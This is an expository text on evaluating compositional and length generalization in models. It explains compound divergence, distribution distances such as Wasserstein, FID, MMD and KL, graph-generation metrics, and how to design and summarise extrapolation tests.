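Size ratio and concept distance each describe a single test composition. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) compare the whole training set with the whole test set. They call the parts atoms and the combinations of parts compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" All the atoms are familiar, but "Did Christopher Nolan direct" is a new compound. In their view, a good test keeps atom frequencies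 nearly the same in both sets and makes compound frequencies as different as possible.

If compound k has frequency pₖ in the training set and qₖ in the test set, the divergence is

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

Compound divergence is 0 when the training and test sets have identical compound frequencies and 1 when they have no compound in common. Suppose there are three compounds, with training frequencies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and test frequencies (0, 0.5, 0.5). The terms for the first and third compounds are 0, because one of the two frequencies is 0. The term for the second is 0.5^α · 0.5^(1−α) = 0.5, so the divergence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

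Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the training and test sets alike, and to 0.1 for compounds. With the smaller value, the divergence depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. Suppose two compounds have frequencies of 10 and 90 per cent in the test set, and 90 and 10 per cent in training. The divergence is then 0.15 with α = 0.1 and 0.4 with α = 0.5. If the second compound never occurs in training, the divergence with α = 0.1 rises to 0.87. Since small compounds usually occur inside larger ones, the researchers also give less weight to compounds that nearly always appear as part of the same larger one, to avoid counting them twice.

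Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) is a set of 239,357 questions generated by a program from 443 rules. The model has to translate each question into a database query that would answer it. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are the ways rules apply to one another's results. An algorithm sorted the questions into training and test sets with a chosen compound divergence, which measures how much the frequencies of compounds differ between the two sets, while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02. On a random split, three kinds of network got 97 to 99 per cent of the queries right. On splits with the largest compound divergence the algorithm could reach, about 0.7, they got 15 to 19 per cent right, despite having about 96,000 training questions.

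Across different splits, compound divergence explained 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while the ratio between the average lengths of training and test examples explained only 11 to 22 per cent. The low figure for length does not show that length is harmless, because the splits with the largest divergence differed only moderately in length, with training queries averaging 73 to 84 per cent of the length of test queries. Another split put only queries above a certain length in the test set. Its compound divergence was just 0.18, but the networks did worse on it than that figure would suggest. Keysers and colleagues think the difference in length is one likely reason. Compound divergence can therefore understate how hard an extrapolation test is.

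*-CFQ* (2020) applied the measure to much larger training sets and found that a divergence of 0.2 still produced about ten times as many errors as a random split, although extra data helped more at high divergence than at low. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) uses maximum-divergence splits of SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "jump twice" paired with the actions they stand for.

A more serious objection to compound divergence is that transformers can do better on tests it rates as more distant. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) kept the test set fixed and added variety to the training data. In one experiment, the verb "jump" occurred in training only as a one-word command, and the test used it in longer ones. They added up to 90 invented verbs to the training commands and kept the total amount of data roughly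 constant. They did the same for two larger kinds of phrase. In all three cases, accuracy rose from about 3 per cent or less to between 60 and 90 per cent, and compound divergence rose too.

The formula explains why the divergence rose. If a test set and a training set contain only the same two compounds, equally common in each, the divergence is 0. If new compounds then take up 80 per cent of the training set, the original two fall to 10 per cent each and the divergence rises to 0.15, although the training data still contain everything the test requires. Moisio and colleagues call the measure too vague to be a general test of compositional difficulty. Their training sets also changed the atom frequencies, which Keysers and colleagues deliberately hold nearly constant, so the result does not contradict the original finding under its own conditions. But it does show that a distance between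 two sets of frequencies can rise either because the test set has become less like the training data or because the training data have become more varied, and the measure cannot distinguish the two.

### Unseen sequences that compute a familiar function

By all these measures, a composition is new if its combination of parts is new. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, point out that a new sequence of operations can compute a function the model has already learned. One of their operations sorts the letters of a string and another returns its most frequent letter. The result is the same in either order, so a model trained on one order already has the right answers for the other.

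They trained small transformers on sequences of six such operations, using only the final outputs. Accuracy was 4 per cent when no test sequence computed even approximately the same function as a training sequence, and 70 per cent when all of them did. In another version, each operation was a random one-to-one lookup table, and different sequences almost never computed the same function. There, models trained on final outputs scored zero on new sequences of every length from two to six, even though the test sequences were no longer than the training ones. Models that also trained on the intermediate results were nearly perfect. The researchers conclude that a composition should count as unseen only if no training composition computes the same function.

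The size ratio can overstate how far a longer composition lies from the training data. In the sum task, a list of 40 numbers that includes 25 zeros has the same sum as the other 15 numbers. The size ratio is 2, but the sum is no harder than a familiar one for a model that has learned to skip zeros.

Pruthi and colleagues also measure how much the test set differs from the training set in where each operation appears and which operations appear next to each other. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q · log(q/p), where q is the frequency in the test set and p the frequency in training. For positions, they compute it at each place in the sequence and take the average. For neighbours, they compute it over all adjacent pairs. Accuracy fell steadily as the position divergence grew, both for models trained only on final outputs and for those trained on intermediate results. When the researchers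 varied the number of operations, the models trained on intermediate results did well only close to the number used in training, and both divergences grew further from that number.

### Longer problems made of familiar steps

If a model writes out the running remainders of a sum modulo 5, only 25 different steps are possible, one for each pair of remainder and next number. Training on lists of up to 20 numbers covers them all many times over. The measures give contradictory answers about a test on lists of 40:

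- The size ratio is 2.
- The neighbour measure is 0, if the numbers are random, because adjacent pairs are equally common in short and long lists.
- The position measure is infinite, because no training list had a number in the 21st place or later.
- Compound divergence is 0 if each step counts as a compound, and 1 if only whole lists do.

These figures are all correct, but which one is useful depends on how the model computes each step. If it uses only the last remainder and the next number, the fortieth step is the same kind of step as the tenth, but if it relies on absolute positions in the list, even the twenty-first is unlike any in training.

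A task can take more steps without requiring more memory. A running modular sum, for example, requires storing only one remainder, however long the list. Constant-space generalization is success on problems that take more steps than those in training but no more memory. An ordinary language model does not automatically benefit from the small memory requirement, because everything it writes stays in its context, which grows with the number of steps even when most of it is no longer needed.

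Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, analyse a format in which the model writes a segment of reasoning, ends it with a summary, and starts the next segment from the summary alone. They prove that a transformer using this format can carry out any computation with a context that grows only with the memory the computation needs, while the total amount of text grows with the number of steps.

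They then trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by a standard search, which fills in cells and backs up after a contradiction. The models reliably solved very hard puzzles as long as the summaries kept the context short. Models of the same size that kept all their reasoning in context failed once it grew beyond a certain length. A larger model handled longer contexts, but storing its internal numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference. Reasoning with and without summaries imitates the same search, so a distance based on the number of search steps would not distinguish the two, but one based on the length of the longest segment would. Systems that divide a long problem among separate calls to a language model likewise try to keep each call's input short.

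## How far the generated output lies from the right output

The size ratio, concept distance and compound divergence all describe the generator's task. An extrapolation test also needs a measure of how wrong the generator's output is, and the best one to use depends mainly on whether the task has one right answer or many.

### Tasks with one right answer

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of outputs that agree with the right answer in every element. Per-element accuracy is the share of positions that hold the right element. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the right answer. These three measures can disagree about the same output. In the string task of Hupkes and colleagues, the right answer to "append swap F G H , repeat I J" is H G F I J I J. Here are three wrong answers:

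| Output | Exact match | Positions right | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G F I J I J | no | 0 of 7 | 1 |
| H G F I J I I | no | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| H G F I J | no | 5 of 7 | 2 |

The output in the top row lacks only its first letter, but this moves every other letter one place to the left, so every position is wrong. The output in the bottom row stops two letters early. It scores far better than the top one on per-element accuracy but worse on edit distance. Early stopping matters in extrapolation tests because a model that never produces an answer longer than those it saw in training would make this mistake.

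One mistake can also make later outputs wrong. For the list 2 1 0 3 4, the running sums modulo 5 are 2 3 3 1 0. If a model makes one mistake at the third number and then continues correctly from its own result, it writes 2 3 4 2 1. Four of its five steps are right, but only two of its five outputs are, so its accuracy is 40 per cent. With teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier outputs at each step, its accuracy would be 80 per cent.

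Exact matches, like valid trees, become rarer with size even if the rate of mistakes per element stays the same. If each element is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the exact-match rate is 82 per cent for 20 elements, 67 per cent for 40 and 13 per cent for 200. Edit distance also tends to grow with length, so experimenters often divide it by the length of the right answer.

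### Many right answers that can be checked singly

Some tasks have many right answers, but a program can check each output without a stored solution. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) includes a card game similar to Countdown, with four cards and a target of 12 or 24. In some problems, red cards count double. With the two of hearts, three of spades, queen of clubs and four of diamonds, the values are 4, 3, 12 and 8. Both (8 − 4) × 3 + 12 and 12 × 4 − 8 × 3 equal 24, so an exact-match test against one formula would reject the other. The checking program instead tests whether the formula follows the rules, uses every card and equals the target. A language model trained on two rules separately solved 4.9 per cent of the problems that combined them when it reasoned in ordinary text, and 12.3 per cent when it reasoned in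 internal vectors.

Checking an image usually requires another trained model. In *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores*, Yu and Gao (2025) checked generated CLEVR scenes with SAM2, a model that divides an image into regions. They treated the largest region as the background and counted a requested position as filled if it lay outside that region. An image counted as correct if all its requested positions were filled. This check finds missing objects, but a scene with extra objects in the wrong places could still pass.

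Farid and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the shape, colour and size of a generated object, and counted an image as correct if all three matched the request. They also tested the classifiers on deliberately damaged real images. Under the heaviest blur, accuracy on all three attributes together fell to zero, as it should, but the classifiers still identified the colour correctly every time. A high score for colour alone therefore does not show that the generator drew a recognisable object.

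The share of correct outputs also doesn't measure variety. A graph generator meant to produce trees would score 100 per cent even if it returned the same tree every time. To detect this, experimenters compare the whole set of outputs with a reference sample, a set of correct examples of the target size.

### Wasserstein distance and a yardstick

The Wasserstein-2 distance treats the two distributions as piles of sand and measures how far the sand in one has to move to form the other:

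W₂(P, Q)² = min E‖x − y‖²

Here x comes from P, y comes from Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. In one dimension, with equally many samples from each distribution, the best pairing matches the samples in sorted order. For the samples 0, 2, 4 from P and 1, 2, 6 from Q, the differences are 1, 0 and 2, the mean of their squares is 5/3, and the distance is the square root of that mean, 1.29.

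In many dimensions, finding the best pairing is expensive. The sliced version projects both sets of samples onto a line, computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting, and repeats this for many random directions θ:

SW₂(P, Q)² = average over θ of W₂(P_θ, Q_θ)²

Suppose the right outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 10 in every direction, and the generator returns one with the same centre and variance 1. On any line, the standard deviations are √10 ≈ 3.16 and 1. Sorting pairs a generated point at z with a target point at 3.16z, so the sliced Wasserstein-2 distance is √10 − 1, or about 2.16. Other errors in the variance give these values:

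| Variance of the output (target 10) | Sliced Wasserstein-2 distance |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same point every time) | 3.16 |
| 1 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.31 |

On this scale, a score of 2.16 means the generator has lost most of the target's spread, and a score of 0.3 is a modest error. The scale applies only to targets of this width. If every coordinate were ten times larger, the same fault would score 21.6, so it helps to divide the score by the target's standard deviation, which gives 0.68 in the example.

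Different faults can produce the same score. In two dimensions, an output distribution with the right shape but a centre 3.06 units from the target's would also score 2.16. The full Wasserstein-2 distance depends on the number of dimensions, d. In the earlier example it is 2.16 × √d, which is 3.06 for two dimensions and 21.6 for a hundred, while the sliced distance stays at 2.16.

### Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy

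The Fréchet distance reduces each set of samples to its mean μ and covariance matrix C, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. For the one-dimensional example, it gives 10 + 1 − 2√10 = 4.68, the square of 2.16. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score for image generators, applies the formula to numbers that the Inception image classifier computes from each picture. The distance depends only on the means and covariances, so it is zero between a standard Gaussian and a fair coin that gives −1 or 1, which have the same mean and variance.

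Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures the similarity of two samples:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

MMD² adds the average similarity within the reference sample to the average similarity within the generated sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel. *Generator-based Graph Generation via Heat Diffusion* (2026) points out that MMD is a true distance only if the kernel is "characteristic", meaning that MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The linear kernel, x · y, does not have this property. With it, MMD² is the squared distance between the means, which is zero in the variance example.

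A common characteristic kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h determines how close two samples must be to count as similar. In one dimension, the same two distributions from the variance example have an MMD² of 0.22 with h = 1 and 0.005 with h = 10, so an MMD value means little without the kernel and its bandwidth.

### Outputs outside the support of the target

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Pruthi and colleagues used on training and test sets, compares probabilities instead of positions. For continuous outputs, the sum becomes an integral:

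KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx

In the variance example, the KL divergence is 3.35 per dimension if P is the target and Q the output, and 0.70 if they are swapped. Both values are finite because a Gaussian gives some density to every point. If P gives probability to a region where Q gives none, the ratio P/Q has a zero denominator there, so the divergence is infinite. Suppose the target is uniform between 0 and 1, one generator's output is uniform between 1.1 and 2.1, and another's is uniform between 100 and 101. The KL divergence is infinite for both generators, although their Wasserstein-2 distances from the target are 1.1 and 100.

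The same thing happens in an extrapolation test. If nine objects are requested, pictures with eight and pictures with three are both outside the support of the target, so the KL divergence does not distinguish a generator that loses one object from one that loses six. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares both distributions with their average, but it has its maximum value of 1 in both cases.

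Yu and Gao used a different measure, the Chamfer distance, to compare sets of points in the plane. For generated points A and target points B, its usual form is

CD = mean over a in A of min_b ‖a − b‖² + mean over b in B of min_a ‖a − b‖²

The mean over A is large when generated points lie far from every target point, and the mean over B is large when generated points miss part of the target. Yu and Gao wanted a measure that works for uniform distributions, where the KL divergence can be undefined, and is highly sensitive to outputs outside the target. They also rejected the Wasserstein distance as too tolerant of outliers, but this reason is weaker than the others because Wasserstein-2 squares its distances too. If 1 per cent of the points lie ten units from the target, they add about 1 to both the squared Wasserstein-2 distance and the Chamfer distance as defined above.

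The Chamfer distance ignores how many points each part of the target receives. If the target has two equal clusters and the generator puts 99 per cent of its points in one, the distance stays small as long as the remaining points cover the other. The distance does grow when the generator misses a region altogether. In one of Yu and Gao's tests, the target was two overlapping circles, and a point counted as accurate if it lay close to either. Two sampling methods scored 99.9 and 100 per cent for accuracy, but their Chamfer distances were 0.033 and 0.157. Since almost all the points from both methods lay close to a circle, the second method's larger distance probably means that it left parts of the circles empty.

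### Probability flow distance

A diffusion model can also generate without adding new noise at each step, so that each starting noise leads to exactly one output. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, use this to compare two distributions p and q. They draw some noise x, follow the score of p to one output and the score of q to another, and measure the distance between the two outputs. Repeating this for many draws gives

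PFD(p, q) = (E‖Φ_p(x) − Φ_q(x)‖²)^½

where Φ is the whole path from noise to output. In practice, they first pass both outputs through a network that describes images, so that the distance is closer to human judgment. Without this network, the probability flow distance is never smaller than the Wasserstein-2 distance, because the shared noise is one way of pairing the samples and the Wasserstein distance uses the best one. In the variance example they are equal, since each path simply rescales the noise.

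This measure is faster than Wasserstein distance and MMD because its computation time grows in proportion to the number of samples, while they compare every sample with every other. On pairs of Gaussians with 4,096 samples, Zhang and colleagues found a relative error of about 0.4 per cent, against 2 per cent for FID and Wasserstein-2.

However, the method needs the score of the target distribution. Zhang and colleagues study distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one that supplies this score. For scenes with twelve objects, an experimenter would need a second model that already generates them correctly. The theorem on how many samples are enough also assumes a limit on the difference between the two scores, and the required number of samples rises with that limit. A large difference is most likely far from the training data.

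Zhang and colleagues prove that their distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route. This helps to locate the source of an error. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, study generators that combine several learned distributions to produce a composition absent from training. The distance from the output to the target is at most the sum of two distances:

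- from the output to the exact combination of the learned distributions, which is the error of the sampling procedure;
- from that exact combination to the target, which is the error in what the model learned.

Better sampling can reduce only the first of these. The KL divergence does not allow this split because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

### Fréchet distance and new combinations of attributes

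Farid and colleagues also tested generators on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using three attributes with two values each (gender, smiling or not, and black or blond hair). The models trained on four of the eight combinations, with 10,000 images of each. The other four differed from the nearest trained combination in one or two attributes. Every combination has three attributes, so this tests new combinations, not longer ones.

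The researchers found no established measure of whether such images have the requested attributes, so they made their own. They generated 100 faces for the combination two changes away and used DINOv2, a network that extracts image features, to find the most similar real photographs from all eight combinations. An output counted as correct if its nearest photograph had the requested attributes. They also report results for the five nearest photographs.

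The models were DiT, a diffusion model; MaskGIT, which fills in an image's discrete tokens over several rounds; and a version of MaskGIT that also learned to predict continuous internal values.

| Model | Retrieval, nearest photo | Retrieval, five nearest | FID, trained combinations | FID, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 27% | 36% | 110 | 119 |
| MaskGIT | 21% | 16% | 114 | 162 |
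| MaskGIT with continuous loss | 31% | 27% | 117 | 121 |

If all eight combinations were equally likely, guessing would score 12.5 per cent. With 100 images, each retrieval score has a standard error of four or five points, so the differences in the first column could be due to chance. The gap between 36 and 16 per cent is harder to explain by chance.

Farid and colleagues warn that Fréchet distances do not measure compositionality, and the table shows why. DiT's FID was only 9 points worse on new combinations than on trained ones, but most of its faces in the hardest combination were closest to photographs with other attributes. FID compares one set of images with another and does not check whether each image fits its request. If a generator gave blond hair when asked for black and black when asked for blond, the set would contain the same mixture of faces, and its FID would not change.

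Retrieval also shows what a generator produces instead of the right output. In a similar test on driving videos, the training data included left turns by day and right turns by night, but no left turns by night. When the opening frames called for a left turn by night, 56 per cent of the MaskGIT version's clips most resembled right turns by night, and only 14 per cent most resembled the correct class. For the DiT version, the figures were 34 and 43 per cent. Random guessing among the six equal-sized classes would be correct 17 per cent of the time.

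### Weaknesses of MMD for graphs

To compare sets of graphs, researchers usually convert each graph into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and compute an MMD for each type of descriptor. Common descriptors record how many edges each node has (degree), how often the neighbours of a node are joined to each other (clustering), and the positions of nodes within small subgraphs (orbits). Another is the spectrum, the eigenvalues of a matrix that represents the graph.

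Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) argue in *PolyGraph Discrepancy* that MMD values have no absolute scale. Even with a kernel that limits MMD² to the range from 0 to 2, a value like 0.05 has no fixed meaning. Values for different descriptors are not comparable either, so there is no principled way to choose between a generator that does better on degree and one that does better on orbits.

Some measures also respond poorly to a loss of variety. *Graph Generative Models Evaluation with Masked Autoencoder* (2025) distinguishes mode dropping, where the output lacks a whole type of graph, from mode collapse, where the graphs within a type are too alike. Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, produced both faults on purpose. They sorted real graphs into clusters, then either deleted clusters one by one or replaced each graph with the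 most typical member of its cluster. A good measure should rise steadily as the damage increases, giving a rank correlation of 1. For mode collapse, the MMDs based on degree, clustering and orbits all had correlations below 0.5.

Measures based on nearest neighbours did better. To compute recall, one draws a sphere around each generated graph's descriptor that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, then finds the share of real graphs inside at least one sphere. Precision swaps the two sets, so it measures realism, not variety. On the variety tests, recall had an average correlation of 0.93 and precision −0.25. MMD also reached 0.95 when Thompson and colleagues took the descriptors from a graph neural network with random weights and used the exponential kernel. The weakness therefore comes more from the usual descriptors and kernels than from MMD itself.

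*Beyond MMD* (Romano, Grassia and Mangioni, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise what kind of network a graph represents, and it identified 92 per cent of real connectomes (maps of connections in a brain) correctly. Two generators, GRAN and EDGE, were then trained on connectomes. The classifier labelled 97 per cent of GRAN's graphs and all of EDGE's as a different class, biological networks, although the orbit MMDs were only about 0.015. The spectral MMDs were much larger, at 0.75 and 1.15, so one of the usual measures did detect a problem. The labels should be read with caution because the classifier has to put every graph into one of its known classes. It labelled 83 per cent of GRAN's biological graphs correctly, but it also labelled more than 80 per cent of GRAN's connectomes, infrastructure networks and internet graphs as biological, so the 83 per cent is weak evidence that GRAN had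 learned what biological networks look like.

Krimmel and colleagues propose training a classifier to distinguish generated graphs from real ones. They divide both sets into halves, train the classifier on one half and test it on the other. How well it separates the graphs gives a lower bound, between 0 and 1, on the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions. They repeat this for several graph descriptors, choose the best one using only the training half, and report its score. A low score can mean that the graphs are alike or that the classifier missed the difference. If none of the generated graphs has the right structure, the score can reach 1 whether the errors are small or large.

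### Problems at larger sizes

All these comparisons require correct examples of the target size. A program can generate as many sums, trees or planar graphs as the experimenter wants, but there may be no photographs of twelve particular objects. Comparing outputs with the training data instead can be misleading. Yu and Gao improved the accuracy of their CLEVR scenes by discarding images that seemed to lack an object, but FID against the training set became worse. They suspect that discarding images reduced variety. Using the training set as the reference may also have contributed, because correct scenes with more objects than the training images would increase the distance.

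Zhao, Ren and colleagues, in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, measure a few readable features of the images, such as the number, colour and position of the objects, instead of comparing whole images. The experimenter knows what distribution these features should have, so no reference pictures are needed. If the request is for nine objects, for example, all the probability should be on nine. In these experiments, human judges counted the objects. The method does not detect errors in features that the experimenter did not choose to measure.

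Scores at different sizes are also hard to compare. The full Wasserstein distance grows with the number of dimensions, and the number of small subgraphs in a graph grows with the number of nodes. Many experimenters set the bandwidth of an MMD kernel to the median distance between samples, which changes the scale at every size. Thompson and colleagues recommend splitting the real data in half and measuring the distance between the halves, to estimate the score a perfect generator would get. On grid graphs, their preferred MMD was 0.042 between two halves of the real data, about 0.06 for GRAN, and 0.15 to 0.18 for another generator, GraphRNN. One version of GRAN scored lower than the real halves on the degree measure, so that measure could no longer show any fault in it. An extrapolation test has to compute this baseline separately for each size before summarizing the results, for example as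 the largest size at which a model is reliable.

Small samples make the distance look larger than it is. The usual estimate of MMD² compares each sample with itself, and for the exponential kernel that similarity is always 1. For two sets of 20 numbers from the same standard Gaussian, with h = 1, the expected estimate is 0.042, though the true distance is zero. With 1,000 numbers in each set, it is 0.0008. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes this bias but not the random variation. Graph benchmarks usually have 20 to 40 test graphs, and Krimmel and colleagues found that at this size both bias and variation were large enough to make rankings unreliable. FID has a similar problem because it describes each image with 2,048 numbers, which means estimating about two million variances and covariances. Large outputs take longest to generate, so the largest sizes in a test may well have the fewest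 samples.

Finally, the average distance can be small even when the generator misses some of the right outputs. If 1 per cent of the right outputs form a cluster five units from the rest and the generator never produces it, the Wasserstein-2 distance is about 0.5, less than a quarter of the 2.16 in the variance example. A fault in every output can also barely change the score. Suppose a generator leaves one edge out of every tree with 144 nodes. Only two nodes in each graph have the wrong degree, and the clustering measure does not change, because there are no triangles in a tree or in the two pieces it splits into. The degree and clustering MMDs would be close to zero, although none of the outputs is a tree. Such faults are easy to find by checking each output separately.

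## How to run and summarise a test on longer compositions

An extrapolation test gives one score for each test size, but the scores also depend on how the experimenter chose the training data, the test examples and the final model. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) describes a carefully designed test on running sums modulo 5. The experiment compared several versions of a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each position to the next. The versions differed in how they used attention, which lets a network look directly at earlier positions. The networks trained on lists of 1 to 40 numbers and gave the remainder of the sum so far at every position. The test used 1,024 fixed lists at each of the lengths 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

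### Choosing the training and test data

The experimenter has to know the largest training size exactly, because a few longer examples can change the result. Transformers trained to multiply short numbers normally fail on longer ones, but *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that adding 50 examples with 35-digit numbers to the training set let them multiply numbers of that length. Earlier training also affects the result. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) fine-tuned a small language model from several points in its original training on ordinary text, and later starting points led to better performance on arithmetic and maze problems longer than those used in fine-tuning.

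The parts should stay the same as the size grows. This is easy in the modular sum, where every number is drawn at random from 0 to 4 at every length. For a language model, the parts may be facts, and it may not know all of them. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as which of several historical events came first, and defined depth as the number of facts needed. They kept a question for a given model only if the model knew each fact under several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly on its own. The remaining errors are then mostly in combining the facts. Three models without instruction training passed this check on fewer than five questions at any depth, so their wrong answers can't be used to measure how well they combine facts. The check also shrinks the test, leaving no model with more than 37 questions at depth 8.

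Researchers should choose test sizes before training, so that they can't stop at the last size that looks good, and the sizes should be large enough to require the ability under study. One of Goo and colleagues' networks uses extra attention in all three layers and can access 151 positions without its recurrent memory. It could solve a list of 80 numbers without that memory, so only the tests at 160 and 320 show whether the memory works.

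Random examples can also miss the hard cases. The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, added random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in training, but later tests found that it failed on sums with long chains of carries. The longest chain in a sum of two random 1,000-digit binary numbers is usually only about ten places, whereas 111…1 + 111…1 carries at every place. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion therefore test ten random pairs at a given length and also every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit. Ten random pairs alone would be weak evidence, because a model that is right 74 per cent of the time gets all ten right about once in twenty attempts.

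### Choosing a model and repeating the run

Training produces many versions of a model, and an experimenter who picks the one that scores best on long examples will overstate the model's ability. Goo and colleagues report results for the version from the last of 40,000 training updates. As a check, they also evaluated the version with the lowest error on lists of 40 numbers, the longest used in training. They never used scores on longer lists to choose a version.

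However, scores inside the training range can be a poor guide to scores outside it. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reports results on COGS, a task of turning English sentences into logical formulas, in which the test sentences differ systematically from the training ones. Earlier researchers had stopped training when the score on familiar kinds of sentence no longer improved, and reported 35 per cent accuracy on the test. The same code reached 65 per cent without early stopping, and the paper's best model reached 81 per cent. All the paper's models were about 100 per cent accurate on the familiar kinds, so that score could not distinguish between them.

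They recommend a separate validation set for generalization and a harder test set. For length, one could train on compositions of up to 20 parts, choose the model using those with 21 to 25 parts, and report results on those with 30 or more. Results on 21 to 25 parts then don't count as test results, because they influenced the choice of model.

Results on long examples also vary much more between random seeds than results on short ones. On the string task of Hupkes and colleagues, one version of the transformer that Csordás and colleagues tried averaged 92 per cent accuracy inside the training range, with a standard deviation of 7 points, and 47 per cent on longer expressions, with a standard deviation of 27. Goo and colleagues trained their main networks with seven seeds each, using the same training lists and, where possible, the same initial weights for each version. At length 80, the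 basic network scored 69.2 ± 22.4 per cent, and a version with extra attention in the top layer scored 70.8 ± 8.3. With one run of each, either could have appeared far better. Even with seven seeds, the standard error of the basic network's average is about 8.5 points (22.4/√7), so the two averages are too close to tell apart, and the main difference is in the spread.

Results are clearest in a graph of score against size, with the training range shaded and a separate line for each seed. The graph should also mark the score expected from guessing, which is 20 per cent for the sum modulo 5. Ebrahimi and colleagues rescale accuracy so that 0 means chance. The usual formula is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), so 69.2 per cent becomes 0.62. One of the less successful networks in Goo and colleagues' study scored 19.4 per cent at length 80, or about 0 on this scale.

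### Four summary numbers

The extrapolation gap is the score inside the training range minus the score beyond it. A transformer trained by Csordás and colleagues scored 97 per cent on strings of sizes seen in training and 63 per cent on larger ones, a gap of 34 points. A model that scores 40 per cent inside the range and 35 per cent outside has a gap of only 5 points even though both scores are lower, so a report of the gap should include both scores.

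Ordinary text has no single right continuation, so researchers use perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually follow. Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023), in *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, define a relative gap:

|perplexity at length n − perplexity at length m| / perplexity at length m

Here m is the longest training length. They say that a model extrapolates if this gap stays below a small constant for every n. A rise in perplexity from 20 to 22 gives a gap of 0.1, but so does a fall from 20 to 18, which is an improvement. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) instead computes perplexity separately at each position and requires it to stay at or below a fixed threshold, so a fall doesn't count against the model.

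The largest reliable size, K_max, is the largest size at which a model passes while also passing at every smaller size. The pass mark varies between studies. In the CLEVR study, Bradley counts a model as passing at K objects if at least 50 per cent of its images contain K objects and at least 90 per cent contain at least K − 2. Bradley calls this rule "intentionally generous", since it finds where a model sometimes succeeds. Bradley applied it to 1,024 images per size, using an automatic classifier that counts all objects, including any in the wrong places. The classifier was trained to count only up to ten, which was also the highest K_max in the study, so the best models may have a higher limit.

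The half-success depth, d50, is the depth at which the failure rate first exceeds 50 per cent. If the tested depths lie on either side of that point, one can estimate d50 by drawing a straight line between their failure rates. One model in Yu and colleagues' study failed on 12.0 per cent of questions at depth 2 and 69.8 per cent at depth 4, which puts d50 at 2 + 2 × (50 − 12.0)/(69.8 − 12.0), or about 3.3. The published estimate is a range from 3 to 5, because there were few questions and the researchers grouped nearby depths together.

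The length multiplier is the largest size the model passes divided by the largest size in training. The CLEVR model was trained on up to three objects and has a K_max of 7, so its multiplier is 2.3. Papazov and colleagues report that earlier transformers reached multipliers of 2 to 7 on arithmetic, with a pass mark of 95 per cent. Their own controllers, small networks that read and write digits on a grid, were trained on additions of up to three digits and still made no errors at 5,000 digits, a multiplier of about 1,700. Papazov and colleagues had capped the test at 5,000 digits in advance, so the true multiplier may be higher. The figure of 1,700 also looks large partly because the training numbers were so short.

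### The compounding baseline

Success rates, like exact-match rates, normally fall as problems get longer, even if the model does each step as well as before. If one mistake ruins the answer and the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p solves a t-step problem with probability pᵗ. For p = 0.99, that is 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.82 at 20. If a model solves only 0.30 of the 20-step problems, its average success rate per step is 0.30^(1/20), or about 0.94. If it trained on up to 10 steps and still gets each of the first 10 right with probability 0.99, its average over the next 10 must be about 0.90.

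Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the horizon length, the first number of steps at which success falls below a level s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up

The largest reliable size depends heavily on the pass mark. A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 passes up to 5 steps with a pass mark of 95 per cent, 10 steps with 90 per cent and 68 steps with 50 per cent.

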